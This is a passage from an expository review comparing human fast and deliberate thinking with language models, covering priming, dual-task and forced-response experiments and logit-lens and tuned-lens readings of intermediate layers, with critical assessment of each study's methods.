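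Zhao then showed such pairs to 688 English speakers and asked questions like "Which sounds bigger?" The main experiment covered all 220 contrasts between two vowels or two consonants, with two randomly drawn word pairs for each, for a total of 440 items. The majority chose the word that the models' ratings predicted on 378 items (86 percent). Individual choices matched the prediction 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The majority figure is higher because an item counts as a success even if only 60 percent of people choose the predicted word. As with the temporal illusions, the models predicted the majority's choice better than individual choices.

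The supplement gives a lower figure, 80.8 percent of items, for the consensus of the three models. Zhao also tested each contrast on the scale where the models' ratings differed most, which favors agreement. The match also depends on the model. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, agreed with the majority on 65.8 percent of the items, and the smaller OLMo 2 13B agreed on 56.1 percent, which is close to guessing.

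People answered faster when they chose the predicted word, and faster still on items where most people agreed. Zhao takes this as a sign of quick, intuitive judgment. The speed fits that reading, but the experiment didn't use a deadline or a memory load to limit deliberation, and people also answer easy questions quickly even when they deliberate.

These judgments probably have different sources in people and models. When speakers of Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin and Arabic heard such words without ever seeing them written, they also chose the predicted word more often than not, and their command of English made no difference. The way people form the sounds predicted the ratings well, and vowels made high in the mouth were associated with smallness. Zhao therefore thinks the associations most plausibly come from the experience of producing speech, though the study didn't test this directly.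 GPT-4o rated the words from their spelling alone and has no physical experience of speaking, so something else must lead it to rate a word with an o as larger than one with an i.

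## Experiments with repetition, divided attention and limited processing

Counting answers does not show how people or models arrive at them. Psychologists therefore change the conditions under which people think and check which responses stay the same, as in the two-response paradigm.

Many such experiments rely on a distinction that Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider drew in 1977. Automatic processing is fast, starts as soon as the stimulus appears and resists interference. Controlled processing is slower, depends on context and is easier to disrupt. Reading a familiar word is automatic for most adults, while adding two three-digit numbers in one's head is controlled. A delay, a distraction or too little time should therefore impair controlled processing but leave automatic processing mostly unchanged.

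This resembles the distinction between fast thinking and deliberation, but processing counts as automatic largely because it survives disruption. A fast process could still fail that test by fading after a delay.

### Repetition priming in base and instruct models

People respond faster to a word if they have recently responded to it, an effect called repetition priming. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, looked for the same effect in seven base models and eight instruct models. The models have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), which is small by current standards.

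Each model had to label nouns such as "tiger" and "hammer" as living or nonliving. The 182 target nouns each appeared four times, with a lag of 1, 3, 7 or 15 other trials between appearances. The researchers cleared the context before a noun's first appearance, and after that they kept the earlier words and labels in the prompt.

They defined priming as the change in the log-probability margin since the first exposure:

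priming(i) = margin(i) − margin(1)

Suppose a model receives "hammer" for the first time and assigns "nonliving" a probability of 0.9 and "living" a probability of 0.1. The margin is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2. At the fourth exposure, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, and the margin is about 6.9. Priming is the difference, about 4.7. The model classifies "hammer" correctly both times, so counting correct answers would not reveal the change.

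All seven base models gained more than this. Averaged over the four lags, their margins rose by 5.04 to 6.89 between the first and fourth exposures, which multiplies the odds of the correct label by roughly 150 to 1,000. Lag made no reliable difference for any of the seven models.

The margin rose less in instruct models. The largest gain was 3.80, in Phi-4, while the margin fell by 1.63 in Mistral and by 4.14 in the largest Qwen 2.5. Longer lags lowered the margin in six of the eight models, or in five after a correction for the number of tests. A fall in the margin doesn't necessarily mean that the model mislabeled the word. If the margin drops from 6 to 1.9, the odds still favor the correct label by more than six to one.

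Ren and Wang tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5, so they could look for an effect of scale. The base versions all gained between 5.2 and 5.6. The three smaller instruct versions gained 3.78, 3.31 and 2.31, in order of increasing size, and the largest lost 4.14. But Phi-4, which is as large as that model, gained more than any other instruct model, so size alone can't explain the largest Qwen model's loss.

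Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically and that instruct models process them in a controlled way. They also gave the task to 40 people, whose average response time fell from 648 milliseconds at the first exposure to 539 at the fourth, while their accuracy rose from 92.3 to 97.1 percent. The gain in speed shrank as the lag between exposures grew, but repetition never slowed people down.

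The human experiment used only ten of the 182 nouns, so one or two unusual words could have affected the result. Milliseconds also don't convert into log probabilities, so we can compare the patterns but not the size of the gains, such as 109 milliseconds for people and 5 in the margin for models. People always benefited from repetition, as base models did, and they benefited less at longer lags, as most instruct models did. They also gained more on rare words than on common ones (131 against 87 milliseconds), whereas word frequency made no difference to the models.

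The human result casts doubt on the classification. Deciding in half a second that a tiger is alive is a very clear case of fast thinking, yet it was sensitive to lag. Sensitivity to lag therefore isn't good evidence of deliberation, in people or in models. The definition of controlled processing also requires it to be slower, but an instruct model's processing is no slower than a base model's, since both need one forward pass per token.

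People's memory of a trial fades over a lag, but a model's earlier trials remain in the prompt word for word, and attention can reach them directly. If a base model simply looks up the label it gave last time, it should do so equally well after 15 trials. That robustness wouldn't show that the model resembles a person whose memory has survived a delay.

### Repetition in a harder task

Ren and Wang also used a cloze task, in which people or models fill in a missing word. For example, only 14 percent of people complete "Afraid of getting injured, Zach backed out of the ___" with "fight" when they see the sentence on its own. The task tested whether having recently seen "fight" in a different sentence makes it more likely. It used 21 such words, each with four sentences and lags of up to seven trials. Because a gap like this has no single wrong answer, priming is measured as the change in the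 log probability of the target word.

By the last exposure, base models had gained 2.11 to 4.12, making the word about 8 to 60 times more probable. Instruct models gained 0.61 to 1.85, or about 2 to 6 times. None of them reversed this time, but their gains again shrank with lag, unlike those of the base models.

In the human version of the experiment, 38 participants read complete sentences and later filled in gaps. They produced the target word 11.2 percent of the time without earlier exposure, 28.4 percent after one exposure and 41.7 percent after three. The benefit faded as the lag grew, but at the longest lag they still produced the word 19.8 percent of the time.

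Unlike response times, these percentages can be compared with model probabilities. The rise from 11.2 to 41.7 percent is a gain of about 1.3 in log probability, which is within the range of gains for the instruct models and well below the range for the base models. This comparison is rough because the human responses were pooled across all participants and words before taking the logarithm. People also had time to think, taking 4.82 seconds to produce a correct word after one exposure and 3.41 seconds after three.

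### Where the models' gains come from

To test how much the models relied on their earlier labels, Ren and Wang replaced those labels with dots and left the nouns in place. Base models still gained 0.70 on average, about 15 percent of the full effect. So most of their priming depended on the earlier labels, which fits the idea that they look the label up. The remaining 15 percent is better evidence that the word itself has an effect.

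Without the labels, seven of the eight instruct models got worse at repeated words, with losses of 1.26 to 4.84. The largest Qwen 2.5 model improved at a lag of one and got worse at lags of seven and fifteen. Ren and Wang suggest that an instruct model expects to find its earlier response, and that the response's absence creates a conflict. That is possible, but a conversation in which the model has apparently replied with dots is also unlike its normal input. The instruct models also received the task in a chat format, while the base models did not.

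In another test, the models learned to use the arbitrary labels A and B, and the researchers then swapped the labels' meanings. Three of the seven base models still did better on words they had seen before, and no instruct model did. Unlike the main experiment, this test also compared familiar words with new ones after the model had practiced the task. The base version of Llama 3 started with a margin of 0.98. After the swap, its margin was 5.02 for familiar words and 4.02 for new ones. Most of the improvement therefore came without repetition, presumably because the model had become used to the task. Practice may account for less of the improvement in the main experiment, since "living" and "nonliving" take less getting used to than arbitrary labels. But it may have helped there too, because a noun's first appearance came right after the context was cleared and its later appearances came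 after a series of completed trials.

The most direct evidence about mechanism comes from disabling parts of the models. Each layer has several attention heads, units that each draw on earlier tokens in a different way. In the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, Ren and Wang disabled the ten heads whose attention to a noun's earlier appearances best predicted priming. Priming fell from 6.89 to 2.62 in the base version of Llama 3, compared with 6.12 when ten random heads were disabled. In the base version of Qwen 2.5, it fell from 5.52 to 1.84. Priming hardly changed in the instruct versions, going from 2.05 to 1.97 in Llama 3.

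This shows that attention to earlier appearances causes much of the priming in these two base models. The result for instruct models is harder to interpret because this attention barely predicted priming in them, so ranking heads by that prediction may have missed the heads that contribute to it. Ren and Wang leave open what further training changes, but mention that it may simply teach models to avoid repetition.

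### A second task while reading

Psychologists also test whether a process is automatic by giving people something else to do at the same time. People who read "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" while doing a second task are more likely to think that the bartender did the blending, relying on what is plausible instead of on the grammar.

In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) tried to produce this shift in seven models by mixing sums into the sentences, one symbol after each word, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". Each sentence came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bartender blended the cocktail. The models answered under three conditions: no sums, sums to ignore, and sums to solve. If solving sums acts as a load, accuracy should drop more for implausible sentences than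 for plausible ones, and the gap should be larger than when the models ignore the same sums.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini showed this pattern in four of six sentence types, although the two mini models stayed close to 100 percent correct throughout. The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3) did worse on implausible sentences whenever sums were present, and solving the sums generally made no further difference.

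GPT-4o and the two mini models made the most errors on sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", where the content words alone (chef, send, friend, gift) suggest a sensible event. GPT-4o also often failed on passives. The models seem to have relied on the order of the content words and missed the small words that reverse the meaning.

People showed a similar pattern, but the sample was so small that Emura and Sugawara ran no significance tests. They recruited 33 participants and kept 14 after excluding those who did poorly on the sums or on the plain sentences. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 percentage points without sums, 3.5 points with sums to ignore and 6.4 points with sums to solve.

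### Whether an extra task is a load for a model

Emura and Sugawara argue that the sums use up limited resources that a model needs for grammar. Comparing solved sums with ignored ones is a good control because the sentence and the numbers are the same, but the instructions and the output differ. When models had to solve the sums, they were instructed to put the quality of the arithmetic ahead of the sentence question and to write out the results before answering it. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from that instruction, or from the extra text between the sentence and the answer. Errors were most common with 30-digit numbers, which is consistent with the limited-resources explanation, but those sums also produce the longest text.

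The two tasks also weren't really simultaneous for the models. A person in this experiment sees one word at a time and has to remember the sentence while adding. The whole sentence stays in a model's context, and the sums are done by the time it answers the question. o3-mini and o4-mini, which are reasoning models, can also work through both tasks in a reasoning trace before answering.

In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) added one of three side tasks to reasoning problems and averaged the results of five open models. The side tasks were counting a keyword, doing arithmetic, and maintaining a sequence of three words. The word task is similar to the two-response paradigm's memory task, in which participants remember a dot pattern.

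| Main task | No side task | Three words to maintain | Counting | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Following a chain of statements | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies with a hidden rule | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Having to remember three words did not affect accuracy on the maths problems, where a limited working memory should be most noticeable. But a model has little to remember, because the words are in the prompt. The same task lowered accuracy on analogies by 6.5 points, so extra tasks can interfere. Shuffling the statements across the problems in a prompt, which adds no second task, lowered accuracy on the maths problems far more, from 89.5 to 55.1 percent.

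Gupta and colleagues also trained a small classifier to estimate load from a model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. The classifier distinguished prompts with a side task from those without one almost perfectly. This is useful for predicting poor performance, but the classifier could detect a second task even if that task used up none of the model's capacity.

An added task is therefore a load on a model only in the sense that it often lowers accuracy. The experiments don't show that the tasks compete for a shared, limited capacity, which is what makes dual tasks informative about people. GPT-4o's shift toward plausible readings resembles human behavior, but it could have a different cause.

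### Making people respond at a fixed moment

Limiting time is the most direct way to interrupt human processing. With a deadline, such as the three seconds in the two-response paradigm, people can answer at any point before time runs out. The forced-response paradigm instead fixes when people respond and varies how long they have had to look at the item.

*The forced-response method* (Lee, Sellers and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the flanker task, in which people see a row of five arrows and report the direction of the middle one. The arrows all point the same way in the control version, while the outer arrows point the opposite way from the middle one in the competitor version. Two rectangles fill up over two seconds, and participants have to press a key at the exact moment the rectangles are full. The arrows appear at an unpredictable point in the last second. Processing time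 is the time from when the arrows appear to the key press.

With less than about 200 milliseconds, the 126 participants were guessing and got half the trials right. Given more time, they improved steadily on the control version. On the competitor version, their accuracy first fell below 50 percent, where it stayed between 236 and 415 milliseconds, with the lowest point at 367 milliseconds. By 750 milliseconds it had risen to 91.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent on the control version.

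Guessing between two keys can't produce accuracy below 50 percent, so for a fraction of a second the outer arrows were driving people toward the wrong key. The corrective theory assumes the same order for reasoning problems, with the wrong answer first and the right one later. The whole sequence here takes less than a second, so it is no guide to the bat-and-ball problem, but it shows how strong the evidence for such a sequence can be.

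An ordinary experiment, in which people choose when to respond, would have missed most of this. Response times then depend on caution and habits as well as on processing, so a hasty person may look more efficient than a careful one. People also tend to wait longer than they need to. The gap between the two versions was largest at 391 milliseconds, but when the same participants could respond freely to the competitor version, only about 2 percent of their responses came that early.

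Poth and Krause (2025), in *The forced-response method*, a commentary on this work, point out that other researchers had already used the approach under different names, and question whether it measures ordinary processing. Waiting for arrows while the time to respond approaches may make people unusually alert, and pupil measurements suggest that urgency raises arousal. Lee and colleagues had checked that familiar influences on the flanker task still work under forced timing, for example that larger outer arrows cause more interference. Poth and Krause reply that these checks averaged over all processing times, so they don't show that the brief period of below-chance accuracy would occur without urgency.

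### Model size as a substitute for time

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, looked for the same curve in 108 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They acknowledge that they could not vary a model's processing time, so they compared models of different sizes, from 1 to 110 billion parameters, and treated parameter count as the amount of computation. The team later expanded the tests to 4,410 tasks, which they gave to 47 models, in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

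The tests included the flanker task, with letters or numbers, and the Stroop task, where "RED" might appear in blue and the model has to name the color of the print. Both tasks also had a harder "squared" form, in which the answer options contain a conflict too. If the target is "RED" in blue, the model has to choose the option that reads "BLUE", even if that option is printed in red.

The table compares the results of Luo and colleagues with the human curve from Lee and colleagues. "Least" and "most" refer to time for people and to size for models.

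| Amount | People, flanker task | Models, standard tasks | Models, squared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | Guessing on both versions | Nearly perfect on control, nearly always wrong on competitor | Guessing on both versions |
| Middle | Good on control, below chance on competitor | Nearly perfect on control, below chance on competitor | Mostly guessing |
| Most | Good on both | Nearly perfect on both | Good on control, below chance on competitor |

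Wang and colleagues interpret this as the human pattern of guessing, interference and recovery. But people go through all three stages on one task, whereas the models do so only when the results of two tasks are combined. The smallest models didn't guess on the standard tasks, and the largest didn't recover on the squared tasks. The models therefore match people less closely than the combined curves suggest.

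Comparing models of different sizes is also a weak substitute for giving one model less time. A large model differs from a small one in what it has learned, and often in its design and training data. Emura and Sugawara make this objection to similar studies, which they liken to comparing people with different memory capacities to find out how one person copes under pressure. A model's parameter count is also the same for every item, so it can't show whether a harder item needs more processing.

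Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy below chance shows that large models experience a real conflict and aren't relying on a shortcut, but a shortcut could produce the same result. A model that always picks the option that looks most like the target would be right when nothing conflicts, choosing "RED" in red when the target is "RED" in red. When the target is "RED" in blue and the options are "RED" in blue and "BLUE" in red, it would pick the identical one and be wrong every time. It would score well above chance on the first version and well below chance on the second without ever weighing two answers.

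Wang and colleagues also report two sets of results that can't describe the same models and tasks. They say that average accuracy on the standard tasks fell from 85 percent on control items to 57 percent on competitor items, with some of the largest drops on flanker-style tasks. But their breakdown by task shows flanker drops of only 1 to 4 points, and its ten figures for competitor items average about 81 percent.

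Other experiments vary the conditions within a single model, which is closer to what psychologists do with people. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, 12 of 13 models did better on a competitor trial of the Stroop task if the previous trial was also a competitor. People show this effect too, including in the forced-response experiment. The exception was the most accurate model, which may have had no room to improve. Neuroscience News describes a study in which Suketu Patel and colleagues lengthened the list of mismatched color words. Models performed well with five words, but their accuracy fell toward zero on longer lists.

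These manipulations change what a model has to process, but not how much of its processing it completes. The nearest equivalent to interrupting a person after 300 milliseconds would be to read a model's prediction partway through its layers. Readings from successive layers would give a curve for one model on one item.

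## How an answer changes from layer to layer inside a model

The logit lens reads a prediction from each intermediate layer as if it were the last, which gives a curve of how the answer changes across layers. For example, a model may have to complete "The capital of Illinois is". The correct answer is Springfield, but Chicago is tempting because it is much larger and better known.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

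A model's prediction comes from the list of numbers that it holds for the last token of the prompt, here called h. After the final layer, the model rescales h to a standard size and compares it with a table, W, that has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison gives the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The logit lens takes the list from an earlier layer ℓ and puts it through the same steps:

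p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

Here "norm" is the rescaling and "softmax" is the conversion from scores to probabilities. The method can work because a layer adds to the list it receives instead of replacing it:

h(ℓ + 1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

F(h(ℓ)) is the layer's contribution. The final list is therefore the early list plus the later layers' contributions. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens sets those later contributions to zero.

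Suppose the list had two numbers instead of thousands, and ignore the rescaling. The row for "Springfield" is (1, 2) and the row for "Chicago" is (2, 1). Halfway through the model, the list is (1.5, 0.5). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives Springfield a score of 2.5 and Chicago a score of 3.5. The later layers then add (−0.5, 2), which makes the final list (1, 2.5) and the scores 6 and 4.5. The log-probability margin is Springfield's score minus Chicago's, so it goes from −1 to 1.5. The lens would show Chicago ahead at the halfway point and Springfield ahead at the end.

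The margin compares only those two tokens. A margin of −1 could mean 20 percent for Springfield and 54 percent for Chicago. It could also mean one in a million for Springfield and almost three in a million for Chicago, with some unrelated word far more likely than either.

Even a token with a large lead in the middle of a model may have no effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses or will output. Later layers can overwrite the token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that matters later may never appear near the top. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls the method correlational for this reason. The logit lens can also miss real differences. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that its curves looked the same whether or not a model's answer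 was faithful to its written reasoning.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that early layers encode information in the same format as the last one, which isn't always true. Belrose and colleagues found that it fails on several families of models. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

Sensible-looking predictions can also be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the predictions over a large amount of text and found that the lens consistently gave some tokens more probability than the final layer did. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. On the same scale, the final outputs of a small and a very large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. If the lens gives "Chicago" more probability than "Springfield" at layer 10 whatever the text, Chicago will look like an early answer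 even to questions unrelated to Illinois.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed, adds a correction for each layer:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

The matrix A(ℓ) and the list b(ℓ) translate from the format of layer ℓ into the format of the last layer. Researchers train them on ordinary text to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one, without changing the model. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the logit lens and the tuned lens on a 12-layer model. After the seventh layer, the logit lens ranked the correct next token first 10.8 percent of the time, and the tuned lens 19.0 percent. After the last layer, both reached 39.0 percent because no translation is needed there.

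A trained lens could pick up information that the model never uses. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues erased the features that most affected the tuned lens and measured how much the model's own output changed. The features that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at one layer of Pythia 410M.

### Items with a tempting answer

Hu and Franke (2024), in *Deep and Shallow Thinking in a Single Forward Pass*, applied the logit lens to cognitive reflection problems. They also added statements about personality or about physical or social circumstances to the prompt, expecting them to trigger deeper or shallower thinking, and these shifted the models' preferences. The layer readings suggested that the models favored tempting answers in early layers even when their final answer was correct, which is the order the corrective theory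 describes in people. Hu and Franke called the evidence suggestive, and it came from only a few models.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) then ran a much larger study, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. They tested 18 open language models from six families, with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters, and two open image models. All the language models were base models, because further training can shift probability to tokens unrelated to the answer. The study covered six domains.

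| Domain | Example (correct / tempting) | Items with / without a competitor | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, open question | Illinois: Springfield / Chicago | 42 / 20 | 56 people: accuracy, response time, typing |
| Capitals, two options | Illinois: Springfield / Chicago | 42 / 20 | 41 people: accuracy, response time |
| Animal categories | Whale: mammal / fish | 6 / 13 | 108 people: accuracy, response time, mouse path |
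| Gender cues | A carpenter who is somebody's grandmother: woman / man | 40 / 40 | None |
| Syllogisms | Logic conflicts with belief: valid / invalid, or the reverse | 48 / 144 | Accuracy, response time |
| Object recognition | No tempting answer | None | Accuracy, response time |

In the control versions, the wrong answer is not very tempting. For example, France is paired with Paris and Marseille, a salmon is a fish, and the carpenter is somebody's grandfather. The syllogisms and the human answers to them come from Lampinen and colleagues. Of the 144 control syllogisms, 96 use made-up words, which nobody has beliefs about.

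For the open questions about capitals, Hu and colleagues logged people's every keystroke as well as their response times. Someone who types "Chic", deletes it and types "Springfield" presses the backspace key four times and makes 19 keypresses for an 11-letter answer. The log also shows how long this person waited before typing the final answer. Corrections like this are direct evidence that a person considered another answer first, although some corrections in the log just fix typing mistakes.

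The animal data come from an earlier mouse-tracking experiment by Kieslich and colleagues. The animal's name appeared at the bottom of the screen and two categories appeared in the top corners, and participants moved the mouse to the correct one. People who are sure of the answer tend to move in a nearly straight line. If the path from "whale" to "mammal" bends towards "fish", the wrong category probably attracted the person. Hu and colleagues used four measures of these movements: the area between the path and a straight line, the largest deviation from that line, the number of left-right reversals and the moment of greatest acceleration.

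### Change of mind and time to decision

Hu and colleagues summarize the margins from all the layers in two numbers. The first, change of mind, measures how far a model moves away from its strongest preference for the tempting answer. If m is the lowest margin at any layer and L is the last layer, then:

- change of mind = 0, if m ≥ 0
- change of mind = min{0, margin(L)} − m, if m < 0

The second, time to decision, is the layer from which the margin stays at or above zero until the end. If the model never settles on the correct answer, time to decision is the number of layers.

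Suppose a model has six layers, with margins of 0.2, −1.0, −2.5, −0.5, 0.8 and 1.5. The last margin is positive, so it counts as zero, and change of mind is zero minus the lowest margin, or 0 − (−2.5) = 2.5. Time to decision is 5, because the margin stays positive from layer 5 on. Layer 1 doesn't count because the margin turns negative at layer 2.

Hu and colleagues describe time to decision as the point at which a model begins consistently preferring the correct answer. This is the first layer from which the margin stays at or above zero. But the formula they print takes the maximum of all such layers, not the minimum, so it would always give the last layer, which is 6 in this example.

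Both measures also give values for models that end up wrong. With margins of 0.2, −1.0, −2.5, −2.0, −1.5 and −1.0, the model ends up preferring Chicago, but change of mind is still 1.5 because that preference has weakened since layer 3. Time to decision is 6, the same as for a model that switches to Springfield only at the last layer. An average over many items therefore mixes late decisions with wrong answers. Since competitor items are harder, they could raise the average time to decision just by causing more errors.

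### Where competitor items made a difference

The first experiment compared the two measures on competitor and control items in the five text domains. Both were generally higher for competitor items, but change of mind didn't show the expected increase for gender cues and syllogisms.

On the open questions about capitals, results for competitor items varied by model. OLMo-2 13B favored the tempting city in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones. GPT-2, the smallest model, favored the tempting city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favored the capital throughout. All three consistently favored the capital on control items.

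Across the domains, mid-sized models scored highest on change of mind. This pattern would fit if small models never reach the correct answer and large ones have it from the start. But mid-sized models also tended to score higher on control items, so a high score isn't specific to questions with a tempting answer. The largest models settled on the correct answer earliest, and competitor items delayed them less than smaller models.

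The middle of this range therefore seems to fit the corrective theory best. Hagendorff and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' answers, with tempting errors most common in models of intermediate strength. In both cases, models may pass through a stage of resembling people as they improve.

### Predicting what people do

A model's early preference for Chicago would be more interesting if it predicted where people hesitate. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues tested whether measurements from a model's layers predict human accuracy and signs of effort better than the model's final output does.

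Hu and colleagues started with regressions that used four measures from the final layer: how spread out the probabilities are, the rank of the correct answer, its log probability and the margin. They also included interactions between these measures and allowed for some participants being slower or less accurate than others. They then added one layer measure at a time. These included change of mind, time to decision, totals across layers (such as the summed uncertainty) and the layer at which a measure changed most. For each addition they computed a Bayes factor, which shows how strongly the data favor the regression with the extra measure over the one without it.

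In many cases, adding the extra measure improved the prediction. This was also true for the image models, and when the starting regression used the model's middle layer instead of its last. How processing changes from layer to layer therefore seems to carry some information about what people find difficult that a single layer lacks.

How much the layer measures explain is harder to judge. Many combinations of model, layer measure and human measure explained almost none of the variation in the human data. The text domains alone had about 4,000 such combinations (18 models, 14 layer measures and 16 human measures), so some would look successful by chance. Most of the regressions also didn't account for items that people answer slowly for reasons unrelated to the models. If a country's capital is hard to spell, dozens of participants slow down, and a layer measure that happens to be high for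 that country will seem to predict all of their slow responses. With only 42 capitals or 19 animals, a few such coincidences could affect the results.

The regressions on capitals can also show only that a model's answer changes more across layers for the states and countries that people find harder. They can't test whether people and models respond alike to the presence of a competitor, because the human data cover only items that have one.

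Larger models predicted human behavior better for syllogisms and for two-option questions about capitals. For open questions about capitals, the gains from size tapered off, and for animal categories, larger models did worse. A single ranking of models by how closely they resemble people would hide this variation.

Experiments on vision have found a similar link between depth and response time. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested a 24-layer network on an odd-one-out task and measured the earliest layer from which the correct choice stayed stable, which is almost the same as time to decision. This measure correlated with human response time at 0.80, and average response times ranged from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. That correlation is between averages over groups of trials, which removes most of the noise from individual responses. After controlling for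 the network's confidence, the correlation was 0.16, which is statistically reliable but small. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), the time an image network used also correlated with human response time, though only at 0.15 among the 60 percent of images that people labeled fastest.

Other researchers have compared the order of layers with the order of human responses. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for reading, and *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* makes it for the brain activity of people listening to an audiobook. Hu and colleagues make a more modest comparison, because they relate summaries of the whole curve to human behavior and don't match particular layers to particular moments.

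### First intuition or product of the method

When Chicago ranks first at layer 15, it may be an initial answer that later layers correct, or it may rank first for reasons that have little to do with the question.

Word frequency is one reason a model's answer changes from layer to layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow predictions on Wikipedia text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with 33 percent at the last layer. About 80 percent of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. They call the early predictions statistical guesses, made before the model has gathered enough context.

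The tuned lens might have produced this pattern itself, because its training rewards it for predicting common tokens. To test this, the team retrained it with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the top token in most early predictions. The logit lens instead ranks mostly rare tokens highest in the early layers, which the researchers attribute to its failure to decode those layers. Hu and colleagues mainly used the logit lens, so the early layers are the least trustworthy part of their curve.

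In some domains, a fixed preference for certain words would look like a change of answer. Chicago appears in text far more often than Springfield, so a model that favoured the better-known city before it had processed the question would start out wrong about the capital of Illinois. It would start out right about France, where the capital is also the best-known city. Similarly, an early preference for "fish" would be wrong for the whale and right for the salmon, even if the model had not yet used any information about either animal. Hu and colleagues also score only the first token of each answer, so if a model splits "Springfield" into "Spring" and "field", they compare "Chicago" with "Spring".

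Such a preference for particular words would largely cancel out for gender cues and syllogisms, because the same two words ("man" and "woman", or "valid" and "invalid") are the correct answer in some items and the wrong one in others, among both competitor and control items. These are the only two domains where competitor items didn't raise change of mind, which is what one would expect if word preferences caused much of the effect. This isn't proof, because the two domains differ from the others in more than their wording. Hu and colleagues group them as the domains that require reasoning, and reasoning may delay the correct answer without first producing a wrong one.

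Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found an example of such a default. When a model had to label a text "positive" or "negative", "positive" led on average until the last layer. On a negative text, the curve would show the wrong answer giving way to the right one at the last layer, but the early lead of "positive" would come from the default rather than from the text.

Hu and colleagues checked some of their results with the tuned lens, for the models that had one. It predicted the human data about as well as the logit lens did, which makes it less likely that the match with people comes from the logit lens alone. Word frequency could still explain the match, because it affects people too and the tuned lens also picks it up.

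People may think of Chicago for much the same reason. Hu and colleagues chose the largest cities as competitors because people tend to favor names that they recognize or that come to mind easily. So an effect of frequency doesn't rule out a similarity to human intuition. The comparison depends on whether Chicago's early lead is a response to the question, which one could test by giving the model other sentences about Illinois that call for neither city. If Chicago leads Springfield by just as much in the same layers, the lead isn't a first answer about capitals.

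*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracks the probability of a particular word through a 28-layer model, with and without an instruction not to use it. In every condition, the probability stayed close to zero through layer 21 and then rose. When the model obeyed the instruction, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, but when it disobeyed, the probability kept rising. Without the instruction, the prompts where it obeyed and those where it disobeyed had almost identical curves, so a general preference for the word can't explain why the curves separated when the instruction was present.

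This is better evidence that a candidate answer can gain probability and lose it again within one forward pass. But the instruction mentions the forbidden word, which may be why the word gains probability, whereas people can think of Chicago without anyone mentioning it. The reversal also happens in the last few layers, much later than the early preference that Hu and Franke reported.

### Changing the layers to test what they do

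Readings alone can't show that an early lead affects the final answer. To test that, researchers have to change something inside the model and see how its output changes. If Chicago competes with Springfield, weakening Chicago in the middle layers should let Springfield take the lead in an earlier layer or by a larger margin. If Chicago's lead only reflects how the lens reads those layers, the same change should make little difference.

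*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) includes a similar test for a different error. The researchers gave models prompts with incorrectly labeled examples, and the models tended to copy the mistakes. Their predictions were more accurate at intermediate layers than at the final layer. The researchers then disabled certain attention heads that copied the false labels, which recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy without hurting performance on prompts with correct examples. Belrose and colleagues found the same decline with the tuned lens in three more models, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

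These results undermine any general rule that early layers are intuitive and late layers correct them. The order depends on the task, and an answer can be right in the early layers and wrong in the late ones. People can also deliberate from a right answer to a wrong one, but the models in this experiment were copying examples from the prompt, which is a different kind of mistake.

To test what late layers contribute, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues copied the list of numbers at one layer of a model while it was labeling a text as positive or negative. They then inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered A, B, C or D. From a certain depth on, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The tuned lens predicted roughly where this switch would occur in three of the four models, but not in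 Llama 3 8B.

The experiment supports the idea that earlier layers gather the possible answers and later layers choose between them. The wrong answer could lead early in this process, but it doesn't have to. In the multiple-choice task, the leading option kept changing from layer to layer before the model settled on one.

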